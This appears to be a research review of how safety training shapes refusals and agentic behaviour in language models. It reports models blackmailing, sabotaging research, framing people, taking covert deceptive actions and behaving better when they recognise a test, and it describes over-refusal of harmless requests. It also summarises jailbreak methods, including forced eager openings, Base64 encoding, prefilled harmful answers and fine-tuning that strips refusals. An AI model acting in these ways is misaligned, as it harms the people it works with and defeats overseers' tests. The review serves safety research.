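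They first tried training on similar dilemmas. They had Claude generate scenarios in which an assistant could reach its goal by unethical means, collected the model's own responses, and kept those in which it didn't use those means. Supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 of these transcripts reduced the rate of misaligned acts only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

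They then generated new responses to the dilemmas with extra instructions in the system prompt. In the most effective version, they told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly within society's rules and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training, so the model trained only on the resulting answers, which discussed ethics and values more often. This time the rate fell to about 3%. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts.

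| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned acts |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, filtered for correct behaviour | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

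Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, but their comparison doesn't fully separate the two. An instruction to be open and defer to humans can change what an assistant does as well as how it explains itself. For example, it can lead the assistant to raise a concern through proper channels. The filter checked only that the assistant had avoided the unethical option. A cleaner test would delete the reasons from the better answers and leave the actions unchanged.

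Two other changes helped without adding any reasons. Good answers worked better as training data when their prompts told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. In RL, adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts to ordinary harmful-request chats made the model improve faster on the agent tests, even though it never needed the tools.

#### Advice to users in dilemmas

In the most efficient dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act more widely without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold, asks what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests allowing immediate action only where it is easy to reverse. Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the tests.

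The advice model also had the lowest overall rate of misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests gave narrower protection. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two released models differ in many other ways, so the experimental models are better evidence.

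To make the advice data, Claude wrote and revised the users' questions, then answered them under instructions to follow its constitution. The constitution is Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. Claude then reread each exchange alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Skipping the revision of the questions raised the rate of misaligned acts to 2%, an increase within the margin of error, while skipping the final rewrite raised it to 19%.

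That last result complicates the case for teaching reasons. Before the rewrite, the answers already gave advice about dilemmas and were written under instructions to follow the constitution, yet training on them barely improved on the original 22%. Ethical discussion alone was evidently not enough, and the experiment doesn't show what the rewrite added.

### Documents and stories about good conduct

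Kutasov and colleagues also tried to teach models the constitution itself. They generated blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts that discussed it, along with stories about AI systems that behave well, then trained base models on this material, followed by ordinary chats. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% with a large set of documents that emphasised positive stories, although the stories weren't written to target blackmail. The starting rate is higher than the earlier 22% because this test covered only blackmail and used models with less training.

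Some of the stories show a character's thoughts as well as its actions, for example when it sets boundaries or copes with criticism. Adding about 12,000 of these to the other documents reduced misaligned acts by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content matters or any stories about kind, ethical AI would work as well.

A model could learn to recite a constitution without following it. In these experiments, models that recalled more of it also tended to blackmail less. But they gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

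Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar attempt with Gemini 3 Flash. Training on chats that demonstrated the desired traits improved behaviour in all four tests, which all differed from the training chats. Synthetic documents helped in most of the tests. The researchers spent weeks on document training before it worked, and their early models could list the traits but did not yet reliably act on them. Replacing supervised fine-tuning with a form of preference optimisation gave only small, inconsistent gains.

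The Google DeepMind team also found that sensible examples can teach a bad habit when too many follow the same pattern. When they tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification of unclear questions, it began asking for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?"

#### Explanations compared with more rules

Li and colleagues tested midtraining on agents too. Their spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They compared midtraining followed by SFT with SFT on written reasoning alone:

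| Model | Misaligned acts before training | SFT with written reasoning | Midtraining and SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

In a discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one author explained that these models had learned to follow instructions before they read the documents. The agent experiments therefore didn't use the clean order of the cheese experiment, where the base model read the documents first.

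After midtraining, the models also needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples to reach a similar result, depending on the model and on whether the examples included written reasoning. But with enough fine-tuning examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached nearly zero misaligned acts without midtraining. Either examples can teach the same thing as the midtraining documents, but less efficiently, or the test was too easy to show a remaining difference.

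Li and colleagues tested whether explanations work better than rules by writing three specs around the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third broke them into many detailed subrules. The second and third specs were the same length, and all three yielded the same amount of training data. Explanations and subrules both reduced misaligned acts.

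Explanations did have an advantage against one kind of bad reasoning, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the plain rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. The results support explaining rules, but a developer can also get some of the benefit by writing more rules.

### Which gains survive later training

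Developers usually train a model further after teaching it values, so Kutasov and colleagues checked whether the improvements lasted through RL. They prepared four versions of a smaller, Haiku-class Claude model. One had only generic SFT. The other three were trained on constitutional documents and then on generic SFT data, high-quality harmlessness data, or high-quality answers about the model's values. All four then went through the same RL.

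The versions that behaved better before RL stayed ahead throughout it, both in avoiding misaligned acts and in behaving admirably, so the gains from documents and high-quality chats survived. But the RL rewarded harmlessness, which the earlier training had already encouraged. The experiment also didn't include the Sonnet 4 models trained on dilemmas and advice.

However, later training on unrelated data can remove the advantage of training on documents. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to be compassionate towards animals. A version trained on documents scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and answers. This advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. It is also hard to interpret, because the document version was trained on about 5.1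 million relevant tokens and the question-and-answer version on only 0.19 million.

The content of the later training seems to matter. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (*Helpfulness Hurts*, 2026) started from a similar compassion-trained model that scored 60.2% on the English part of a newer version of the test. SFT on general helpfulness data lowered the score to 35.7%. SFT on the same amount of coding data instead gave a score of 65.2%, an increase that could be due to chance.

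*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) also treats as open whether the effects survive later training. It cites one study in which they persisted through RL and another in which they tended to disappear when the model learned to reason. The favourable and unfavourable results may both be right. Anthropic used larger models, far more documents and later training that reinforced the values being taught, while the animal-compassion studies used a small model and later training that ignored or competed with the values being taught.

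Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit a flawed score during RL. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) supports this caution, reporting that document training did not protect models from the wider misbehaviour that can follow reward hacking.

They also acknowledge that their tests cover a finite set of scenarios, so a score of zero does not guarantee safe behaviour elsewhere. Most of the experiments used Sonnet-class and Haiku-class models, and the methods might work less well on more capable models or in another company's training process. They don't fully understand why documents taught the constitution better than chats with the same content.

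### Training a model to reason over written rules

Deliberative alignment teaches a model to consult safety rules from memory before it answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) contrasts this with earlier methods, in which developers used written rules to label or score answers but never trained the model on the rules themselves. The model had to work out the rules from the examples. The new method has four steps:

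1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give a model a set of prompts together with the relevant safety rules, and have it write out its reasoning and an answer. A second model that can see the rules filters out poor results.
3. Delete the rules from the prompts and use SFT to train the model on the reasoning and answers. Because the reasoning refers to the rules, the model learns their content and how to apply them.
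4. Use RL to improve the reasoning, with a scorer that can see the rules.

In an example from OpenAI, a user asks in a simple cipher how to take untraceable payments for a pornographic website without being caught by the police. The model decodes the message, notes that the user is trying to get around its policy, considers the rule on helping people break the law, and refuses. A model that had learned only to refuse plainly worded requests might not have refused this one.

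OpenAI reported that o1, trained in this way, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests. This evidence is directly about refusing users' requests, but o1 also had much more training in reasoning than GPT-4o, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. SFT with reasoning, which Nguyen and colleagues compared with other methods, is a simpler, related approach.

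OpenAI later applied the method to agents in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), teaching o3 and o4-mini a short set of principles against deception. Researchers then measured how often the models took covert actions, which means deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. In more than 180 test environments unlike those used in training, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

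Part of this improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests. The training made them more likely to notice that they were being evaluated, and when researchers removed remarks about this from the models' reasoning, covert actions increased. On separate prompts that resembled real ChatGPT use, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%.

#### Unsafe habits from the starting model

A model can learn to reason about safety and still give the kind of answer it gave before. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small models on safety reasoning written by stronger models. They attribute the remaining unsafe behaviour to the "base model", which in most of their experiments means a model that had already learned to follow instructions but had not yet been trained on the safety reasoning.

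Eight answers were sampled for each harmful prompt. In many cases where a single attempt had produced an unsafe answer, more than half of the eight were safe. The unsafe answers also tended to resemble the starting model more closely than the safe ones did, in both token probabilities and activations.

To use this pattern, Pathmanathan and Huang drew eight answers and selected the one whose activations least resembled the starting model's. Compared with drawing a single answer, this reduced attack success by 28% to 35% on three jailbreak benchmarks. After RL, the method still reduced attack success by 22% to 48%, so RL had not removed the pattern. Choosing one of the eight answers at random made little difference.

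The resemblance doesn't prove that an old habit caused the unsafe answers. Any answer that complies with a harmful request may look like the starting model's, because the starting model usually complied. The selection method does show that the trained models could often produce a safer answer than the one they gave.

Deliberative alignment still reduced the success rate of the PAIR attack from 68% to 18% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 88% to 68% for Llama 3.2 1B. These figures compare each model with its own starting version, so they don't show how much the same amount of training on ordinary refusals would have helped.

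### Reasons without refusal phrases

The experiments in which Kim and Kim varied only the wording of refusals provide a closer test of whether reasons improve them. Besides comparing reasons with and without a stock refusal, they trained models on refusals with no reason, and on reasons that followed the harmless phrase "Thank you for asking!" These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Safety answers in training | Harmless XSTest requests helped | Harmful MaliciousInstruct requests helped | Jailbreak-style requests helped |
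|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 2% | 25% |
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39% | 2% | 21% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 4% | Not reported |
| One of 15 refusal phrases, then reason | 55% | 2% | Not reported |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% | 20% |

Adding a reason to a stock refusal made the model slightly less helpful on harmless requests and did not reduce over-refusal. The same was true of Mistral 7B. Removing the stock refusal produced the large improvement. A fixed opening, even a friendly one, caused most of the over-refusal, probably because it led the model to rely on surface cues such as risky words.

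Reasons seem to have helped more with jailbreaks. Llama complied with 25% of jailbreak-style requests after training on bare refusals, and with 20% or 21% when the training answers gave reasons. For Mistral, the rate fell from 27% to 15% or 16%. Answers with reasons are longer, so the models trained on them got more safety text, which could explain some of the difference.

Removing the refusal phrase slightly increased compliance with direct harmful requests. On MaliciousInstruct, a set of such requests, compliance rose from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral. A developer would have to decide whether answering far more harmless questions is worth that increase.

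The benefit also appeared without fine-tuning. When Kim and Kim put sample exchanges in the Llama base model's prompt, the model helped with 81% of the harmless requests if the safety samples gave only a reason, and with 52% if they also included a stock refusal. The base model could already distinguish many harmless requests from harmful ones, but the stock refusal led it to reject more of the harmless ones.

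### Whether "only fine-tuning" still means anything

Supporters of the data view can cite all these results as some of the best evidence yet that the choice of data determines how safe a model becomes. The researchers used next-token prediction, SFT, preference optimisation and RL, and got very different behaviour by changing the text. Kutasov and colleagues report that the same prompts had similar effects in RL, given suitable rewards.

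The other reading is that the word "only" has lost its meaning. If chosen data can include a constitution, thousands of stories and carefully rewritten ethical advice, then "only fine-tuning on chosen data" rules out almost nothing. The phrase describes both the dataset that reduced misaligned acts to 15% and the one that reduced them to 3%, so a developer can't use it to predict which will work better.

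The second objection is fair against the broad version of the data view, which is true but tells us little. The narrower version makes a real prediction, that a few hundred examples can bring out good behaviour the model already has. By the earlier estimate, 500 refusals take up about 7.5 kilobytes. At the same number of bits per token, the 3-million-token advice set would take up about 560 kilobytes. Anthropic's largest reported collection of constitutional documents has more than 300 million tokens and would take up about 56 megabytes. Smaller sets might have worked, but nobody has shown that a few kilobytes can make an agent behave well in unfamiliar dilemmas.

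Advocates of teaching reasons also claim more than they have shown. Training on explanations changed how models behaved, but the explanations usually came with better actions, more text or more careful editing, so it is unclear how much the explanations themselves contributed. The results also do not show that a model understands a principle as a person would. A model could improve its behaviour in new settings just by learning that certain considerations tend to come before certain actions.

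The evidence is also stronger for agents than for refusals. In the blackmail test, the model has to detect an ethical problem that nobody has pointed out, and a principle can help it do so. In a jailbreak, someone tries to make a harmful request look acceptable and may give false reasons for it. Anthropic's tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing do not measure resistance to such attempts. In Kim and Kim's more direct test, Llama still complied with about one in five jailbreak-style requests after learning from reasons.

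## Why learned refusals fail on unfamiliar requests

If refusals come from ordinary fine-tuning, they should be reliable on requests that resemble the training examples and much less reliable on others. Jailbreaks are a hard test of this because people design them to get past whatever the developers trained for.

### Competing objectives and gaps in coverage

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two explanations for jailbreaks. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. One type of jailbreak tells the model to begin its answer in an eager tone. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it, and a refusal is then unlikely to follow. Another type forbids the words that refusals normally contain.

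The second explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. Its safety examples probably contained no requests in Base64, so it could understand such a request without having learned to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues tried 28 attacks on 32 harmful requests, drawn from the developers' own safety testing. These are some of the attack success rates:

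| Type of request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3% | 0% |
| Eager opening required | 22% | 0% |
| Neutral greeting required | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal words forbidden | 25% | 16% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Best combination of types | 94% | 84% |
| At least one attack works | 100% | 100% |

For GPT-4, replacing the eager opening with a neutral greeting removed most of the effect, as the first explanation predicts. Claude refused every role-play jailbreak, probably because Anthropic had trained it on that type. It also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format, while other types of jailbreak still worked on it. We would expect this pattern from fine-tuning on chosen examples.

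Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve either problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to decode Base64 requests, while the more capable GPT-4 could decode them and often answered. Safety training has to cover each new ability, so they called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model. They traced competing objectives to the training objective, which penalises departures from the starting model and so preserves tendencies learned in pretraining. They suggested that removing this conflict might require introducing human values during pretraining.

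Mismatched generalisation fits the fine-tuning view closely. Competing objectives would challenge it more, because more examples might not help. But Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' weights or training data, and a request for an eager opening may be another type that the safety data did not cover. Jain and colleagues found that jailbreaks produce activations similar to those of safe requests, which is compatible with both explanations.

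### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. This shallow safety alignment, as they call it, is why the eager opening works so well. Llama 2 7B Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI.

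A base model can already continue a refusal once it has been started. When Qi and colleagues made base models begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma 7B. Safety training could therefore succeed on ordinary tests by teaching a model only the first few words of a refusal.

To see whether it does, they compared the aligned model with its base model at each position $k$ in an answer:

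$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})\,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary and gives the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token, given the request $x$ and the answer so far $y_{<k}$. Suppose the aligned model opens with a refusal word with probability 0.95 and the base model with probability 0.05. If we treat all other tokens as one, $D_1$ is about 2.65. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the aligned model might turn to a refusal with probability 0.10 and the base model with probability 0.05, a divergence of only about 0.02.

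Qi and colleagues measured $D_k$ along harmful answers written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. In both Llama and Gemma, it was much higher at the first few tokens than later on, so once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would. Llama 2 7B Chat produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when they supplied 40.

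Ordinary training does little to teach a model more than how to begin a refusal. People don't write example answers that start to help with a crime and then refuse. RL doesn't supply such examples either once the model reliably opens with a refusal, because the model no longer produces harmful openings for a scorer to penalise.

#### Changing the examples or the loss

Qi and colleagues' first remedy was to write the missing examples. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, and trained the model to refuse after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer:

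$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

Half the time $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100, so the answer broke off partway through the harmful text and turned into a refusal. They mixed in harmless instructions with the model's own earlier answers to preserve its other behaviour. Further training on this mixture made Llama 2 7B Chat much harder to attack:

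| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

GCG still worked in about a fifth of cases. Unlike the other attacks, it changes the request itself, which the new examples left alone.

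Their second remedy protects the opening during later fine-tuning. It multiplies the usual SFT correction for token $t$ by a weight:

$$w_t = 2\sigma\big(-\beta_t\,[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})]\big)$$

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it was in the aligned model, with a larger $\beta_t$ making it shrink faster. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 2 for the second to fifth tokens and to 0.1 after that. If training has raised a token's log-probability by 2, the weight is about 0.04 for those early tokens and 0.90 for later ones, so training almost stops changing the opening but continues to change the rest of the answer. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 7B Chat had an attack success rate of 88.9% with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with the weighted loss.

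The first remedy uses the same SFT loss on different examples, even if nobody would naturally write an answer that stops mid-instruction to refuse. The second changes the update rule, but the formula isn't specific to safety. A developer could use it to protect any habit that depends on the first few tokens, such as replying in a particular language. Both remedies are therefore compatible with the fine-tuning view, but they count against the simpler idea that a set of natural-looking refusals is enough.

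Llama 2 and Gemma are also old models. *EvalSafetyGap* cautions that evidence of this kind comes from selected models and does not show that post-training changes only style. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a method that trains models to reason about safety kept the divergence high throughout the answer on safety prompts and low on general ones. High divergence shows that the model has changed but not that every change makes it safer. Even so, shallow alignment is evidently avoidable.

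### Why training changes the opening most

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that training signals weaken over the course of an answer, for two reasons. An early token influences the prediction of every later one, so the weights that process it receive corrections from many terms of the loss. A late prediction also depends on a longer stretch of text, which dilutes its correction as it passes back through the network. In their view, safety training is left incomplete for the later part of the answer.

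To find what safety training had failed to remove, researchers looked for tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. When they penalised these tokens while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was writing, the success rate of attacks that supply the first four tokens of a harmful answer fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 68.0 to 66.8. A training method based on the same idea cut attack success by 48% to 98% across Llama and Qwen models.

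The penalty works, but its success doesn't confirm the explanation. Probabilities sum to one, so wherever two models differ, the base model must give some tokens a higher probability than the other model does. Most of the tokens Bach and colleagues found were punctuation, formatting and common words. Penalising them pushes the model further in the direction its later training had already moved it, which could strengthen refusals whether or not fading signals had weakened them.

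*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure instead to how little a model learns from the later tokens of a refusal. The SFT correction is large for an unlikely first word. But after "I can't help", the base model may already give the next word a probability of 0.9, so the correction to its raw score is only −0.1.

Their proof assumes that the base model eventually becomes almost certain of every next token. When they measured this in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens, but only to around 0.5. Later corrections should therefore shrink but not disappear.

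In Qi and colleagues' recovery examples, a refusal can begin as many as 100 tokens into an answer, where a base model assigns it a low probability. The model should have learned a lot from these examples if the training signal depends on surprise, but little if it fades with position. A set of 256 examples was enough to change the model's behaviour, which favours Lyu and colleagues' account, based on surprise, although nobody designed the experiment to compare the two.

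Their account also implies that longer refusals would not be enough. A model tends to continue whatever it has started, and Lyu and colleagues showed that a short harmful passage can redirect an answer even after a long refusal. They conclude that training has to teach the model to stop writing harmful text wherever it appears.

### Harmless cues tied to refusal

A model can also take a shortcut by learning to associate refusing with the harmless wording in harmful training requests. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video contains the harmless words "help" and "making a video." Xue and colleagues call these learned cues refusal triggers.

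To test this, they took the harmless versions of the training requests from their matched dataset and had GPT-4o paraphrase them at three increasing distances from the original wording. After SFT on a mixture of harmful and harmless data, their Llama 3 8B model refused 71.4% of the harmless versions, 70.6% of the close paraphrases, 64.3% of the looser ones and 45.4% of the loosest. Before training, it had refused less than 4% of each. Over-refusal therefore weakens with distance from the training examples, as the fine-tuning view predicts. In a similar test on Llama 2, activations were closer to those of the triggers for harmless requests that the model refused than for requests it answered.

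We can use a small example to see how one shortcut might cause both over-refusal and missed harm. Let $h$ be 1 if a request is harmful and 0 if not, and let $c$ be 1 if it contains a familiar cue. In the training data, every harmful request has the cue and no harmless request does. Suppose the model learns to refuse when

$$0.3\,h + 0.7\,c > 0.5$$

This rule gets every training example right. But the model refuses a question about legally opening a filing cabinet if it contains the cue, because the question scores 0.7. It also answers a harmful request in unfamiliar wording, which scores only 0.3. Adding harmless examples that contain the cue to the training data would exclude this rule, because it would wrongly refuse them.

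Xue and colleagues varied how closely their harmless training data matched the harmful requests. With the closest match, the model refused 21.1% of ordinary user requests from the Koala collection, and attacks on the SorryBench benchmark succeeded 8.0% of the time. With the loosest match, it refused 60.3% and attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time. The closely matched data taught the model to ignore cues that harmless and harmful requests share, but the model then missed some harmful requests too, which suggests it had been using the same cues to catch them.

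Other work provides evidence that models can miss harm when the wording is unfamiliar. For example, Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained to refuse harmful questions complied more often when a harmful request was phrased as an instruction.

### Refusal in reasoning models

A model that reasons in writing before it answers can decide whether to refuse after its first word. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) looked for the point at which four open models make that decision. For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five pieces of reasoning and five answers from each. Answers that followed the same reasoning varied much less than answers to the same prompt with different reasoning, so the reasoning influences the decision.

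In a Llama model trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model complied. Yamaguchi and colleagues scored compliance with one request about identity theft from 0 to 1. When the reasoning opened by treating the crime as something to figure out, the average score was 0.98. When it opened by noting that someone was asking for such help, the score was 0. The same sentences had similar effects in a Qwen model trained on R1's outputs. In these two models, compliance had come to depend on how the reasoning began instead of how the answer began.

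GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment, reached its decisions more gradually. The comparison used only 32 prompts per model, chosen because the outcome depended heavily on the reasoning, so it does not measure how these models handle typical requests.

#### A drop just before the answer

A refusal can also fail at the end of the reasoning. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier, to estimate from a model's activations how likely the model is to refuse. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the estimate rose as the model worked through a harmful request, stayed high, and then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. The researchers traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, and disabling 3% of the heads brought attack success below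 10%.

They interpret the probe's high estimate as an intention to refuse that the models later suppress. However, they trained the probe on refusals of harmful AdvBench requests and ordinary answers to everyday chats, so it may partly detect harmful topics. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. The models may therefore have represented the requests as harmful throughout without ever being close to refusing.

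A small amount of data repaired most of the damage. Yin and colleagues chose the 700 examples with the largest drops from a set of 40,000. Training a Llama-based model on them cut attack success on JailbreakBench from 32% to 5%. Training on the full set cut it to 2.5%. They did not try 700 random examples, so we can't tell how much the selection mattered. The result still fits the view that a little ordinary training can bring out an ability the model already has.

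#### When the model has to infer the harm

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the same 100 harmful aims in two forms. The first stated the aim outright. The second contained only incomplete pieces, which the model had to combine to work out what the user wanted. Some versions placed the pieces within up to 64,000 tokens of unrelated text.

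On average, 95% to 100% of responses were safe when the text stated the aim, depending on the length of the text, compared with 40% to 60% when the models had to infer it. In the longest texts, GPT-5.2 was safe in 75% to 82% of inferred cases, and Gemini 3 Flash in 2% to 14%. Fu and colleagues counted a response as unsafe only if it received the worst of five grades, so some of the "safe" responses may have been partly harmful.

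More reasoning improved safety. In the longest texts, GPT-OSS-120B was safe in 12% of inferred cases at its lowest reasoning setting and 63% at its highest. The written reasoning of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B suggests why. At the lowest setting, the model usually combined the pieces without identifying the result as harmful, and this became much less common with longer reasoning.

Fu and colleagues also tested two safety-tuned versions of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1:

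| Version | Safe when aim is stated | Safe when aim is inferred | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| SafePATH | 100% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 | 100% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

Safety tuning did carry over to requests whose aims had to be inferred, especially with SafePATH. But both versions also began refusing more than a third of harmless requests that sound dangerous, so some of the gain may come from general caution rather than better inference of the user's aims.

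### Whether any learned skill would fail in the same way

Defenders of the fine-tuning view can reply that failure on unfamiliar inputs is normal. A model fine-tuned to summarise news articles may do badly on poems, but this would not show that summarising needs a special mechanism. On this view, jailbreaks show only that safety training has the same limits as other training.

Fu and colleagues tested part of this reply with a control experiment. They split harmless aims into pieces in the same way and checked whether GPT-OSS-20B could infer them. It did so in 95% to 100% of cases, even in the longest texts. When the inferred aim was harmful, however, its responses to texts of that length were safe in only 40% to 53% of cases. The model's habit of refusing did not generalise to this format, even though it could still combine the pieces.

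The comparison is still somewhat uneven, because combining information draws on everything a model learned in pretraining and later training, whereas refusing depends on a much smaller set of examples. A better control would be a habit taught with a similar amount of data, such as answering cooking questions in bullet points, and tested on requests where the model has to infer that the subject is cooking. None of these studies included such a control.

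Even if the reply is right, it gives little reassurance to anyone who relies on refusals. A summariser that fails on one unusual format in a hundred is still good, because few users will try that format. But people who want harmful help look for the format that fails and share it when they find it. In Wei and colleagues' results, most individual attacks failed more often than they succeeded, yet for every request, at least one attack worked.

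### Refusals in current models

Leading models now do well on direct requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. The old trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones remains, though. In Anthropic's cyber-related tests of its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Sonnet 5 was also slightly more vulnerable when someone else supplied the start of its answer, the weakness Qi and colleagues studied.

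Training has also improved resistance to jailbreaks. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques and reports in its safety overview that the improvement extends to longer interactions. OpenAI also retests Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing, so it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to a new type of attack.

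More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) found that general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance between models, and attributed the gains to engineering effort. Attacks aimed at biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, for some types of request, the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed 40-fold. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

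The research nonprofit FAR.AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. Finding one cost less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

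These costs apply to whole products, which include filters and monitors as well as the model's own refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreaks. The two tests used different requests and attacks, so their figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that filters and monitors provided much of the protection in FAR.AI's test.

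## Whether refusals are lost more easily than other trained skills

If safety training is ordinary fine-tuning, later fine-tuning should weaken refusals about as quickly as it weakens other fine-tuned skills. In 2023, researchers found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data are harmless. This doesn't show that refusals fade faster than comparable skills, because training on new data can also damage other things a neural network has learned. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) traces research on this effect, called "catastrophic forgetting", back to 1989.

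### A hundred harmless examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, compared the two kinds of loss directly. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, on 256 more safety examples each. After that, neither model gave a harmful answer to any request in HEx-PHI. They then fine-tuned both models on 100 pairs of ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca, which took only 25 updates (five passes through the data in batches of 20).

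| Model | Weights updated | Attack success before | Attack success after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | All | 0% | 85.7% | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| Llama | LoRA add-on | 0% | 24.5% | 66.5% | 67.5% |
| Qwen | All | 0% | 72.4% | 74.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen | LoRA add-on | 0% | 0.1% | 74.0% | 74.1% |

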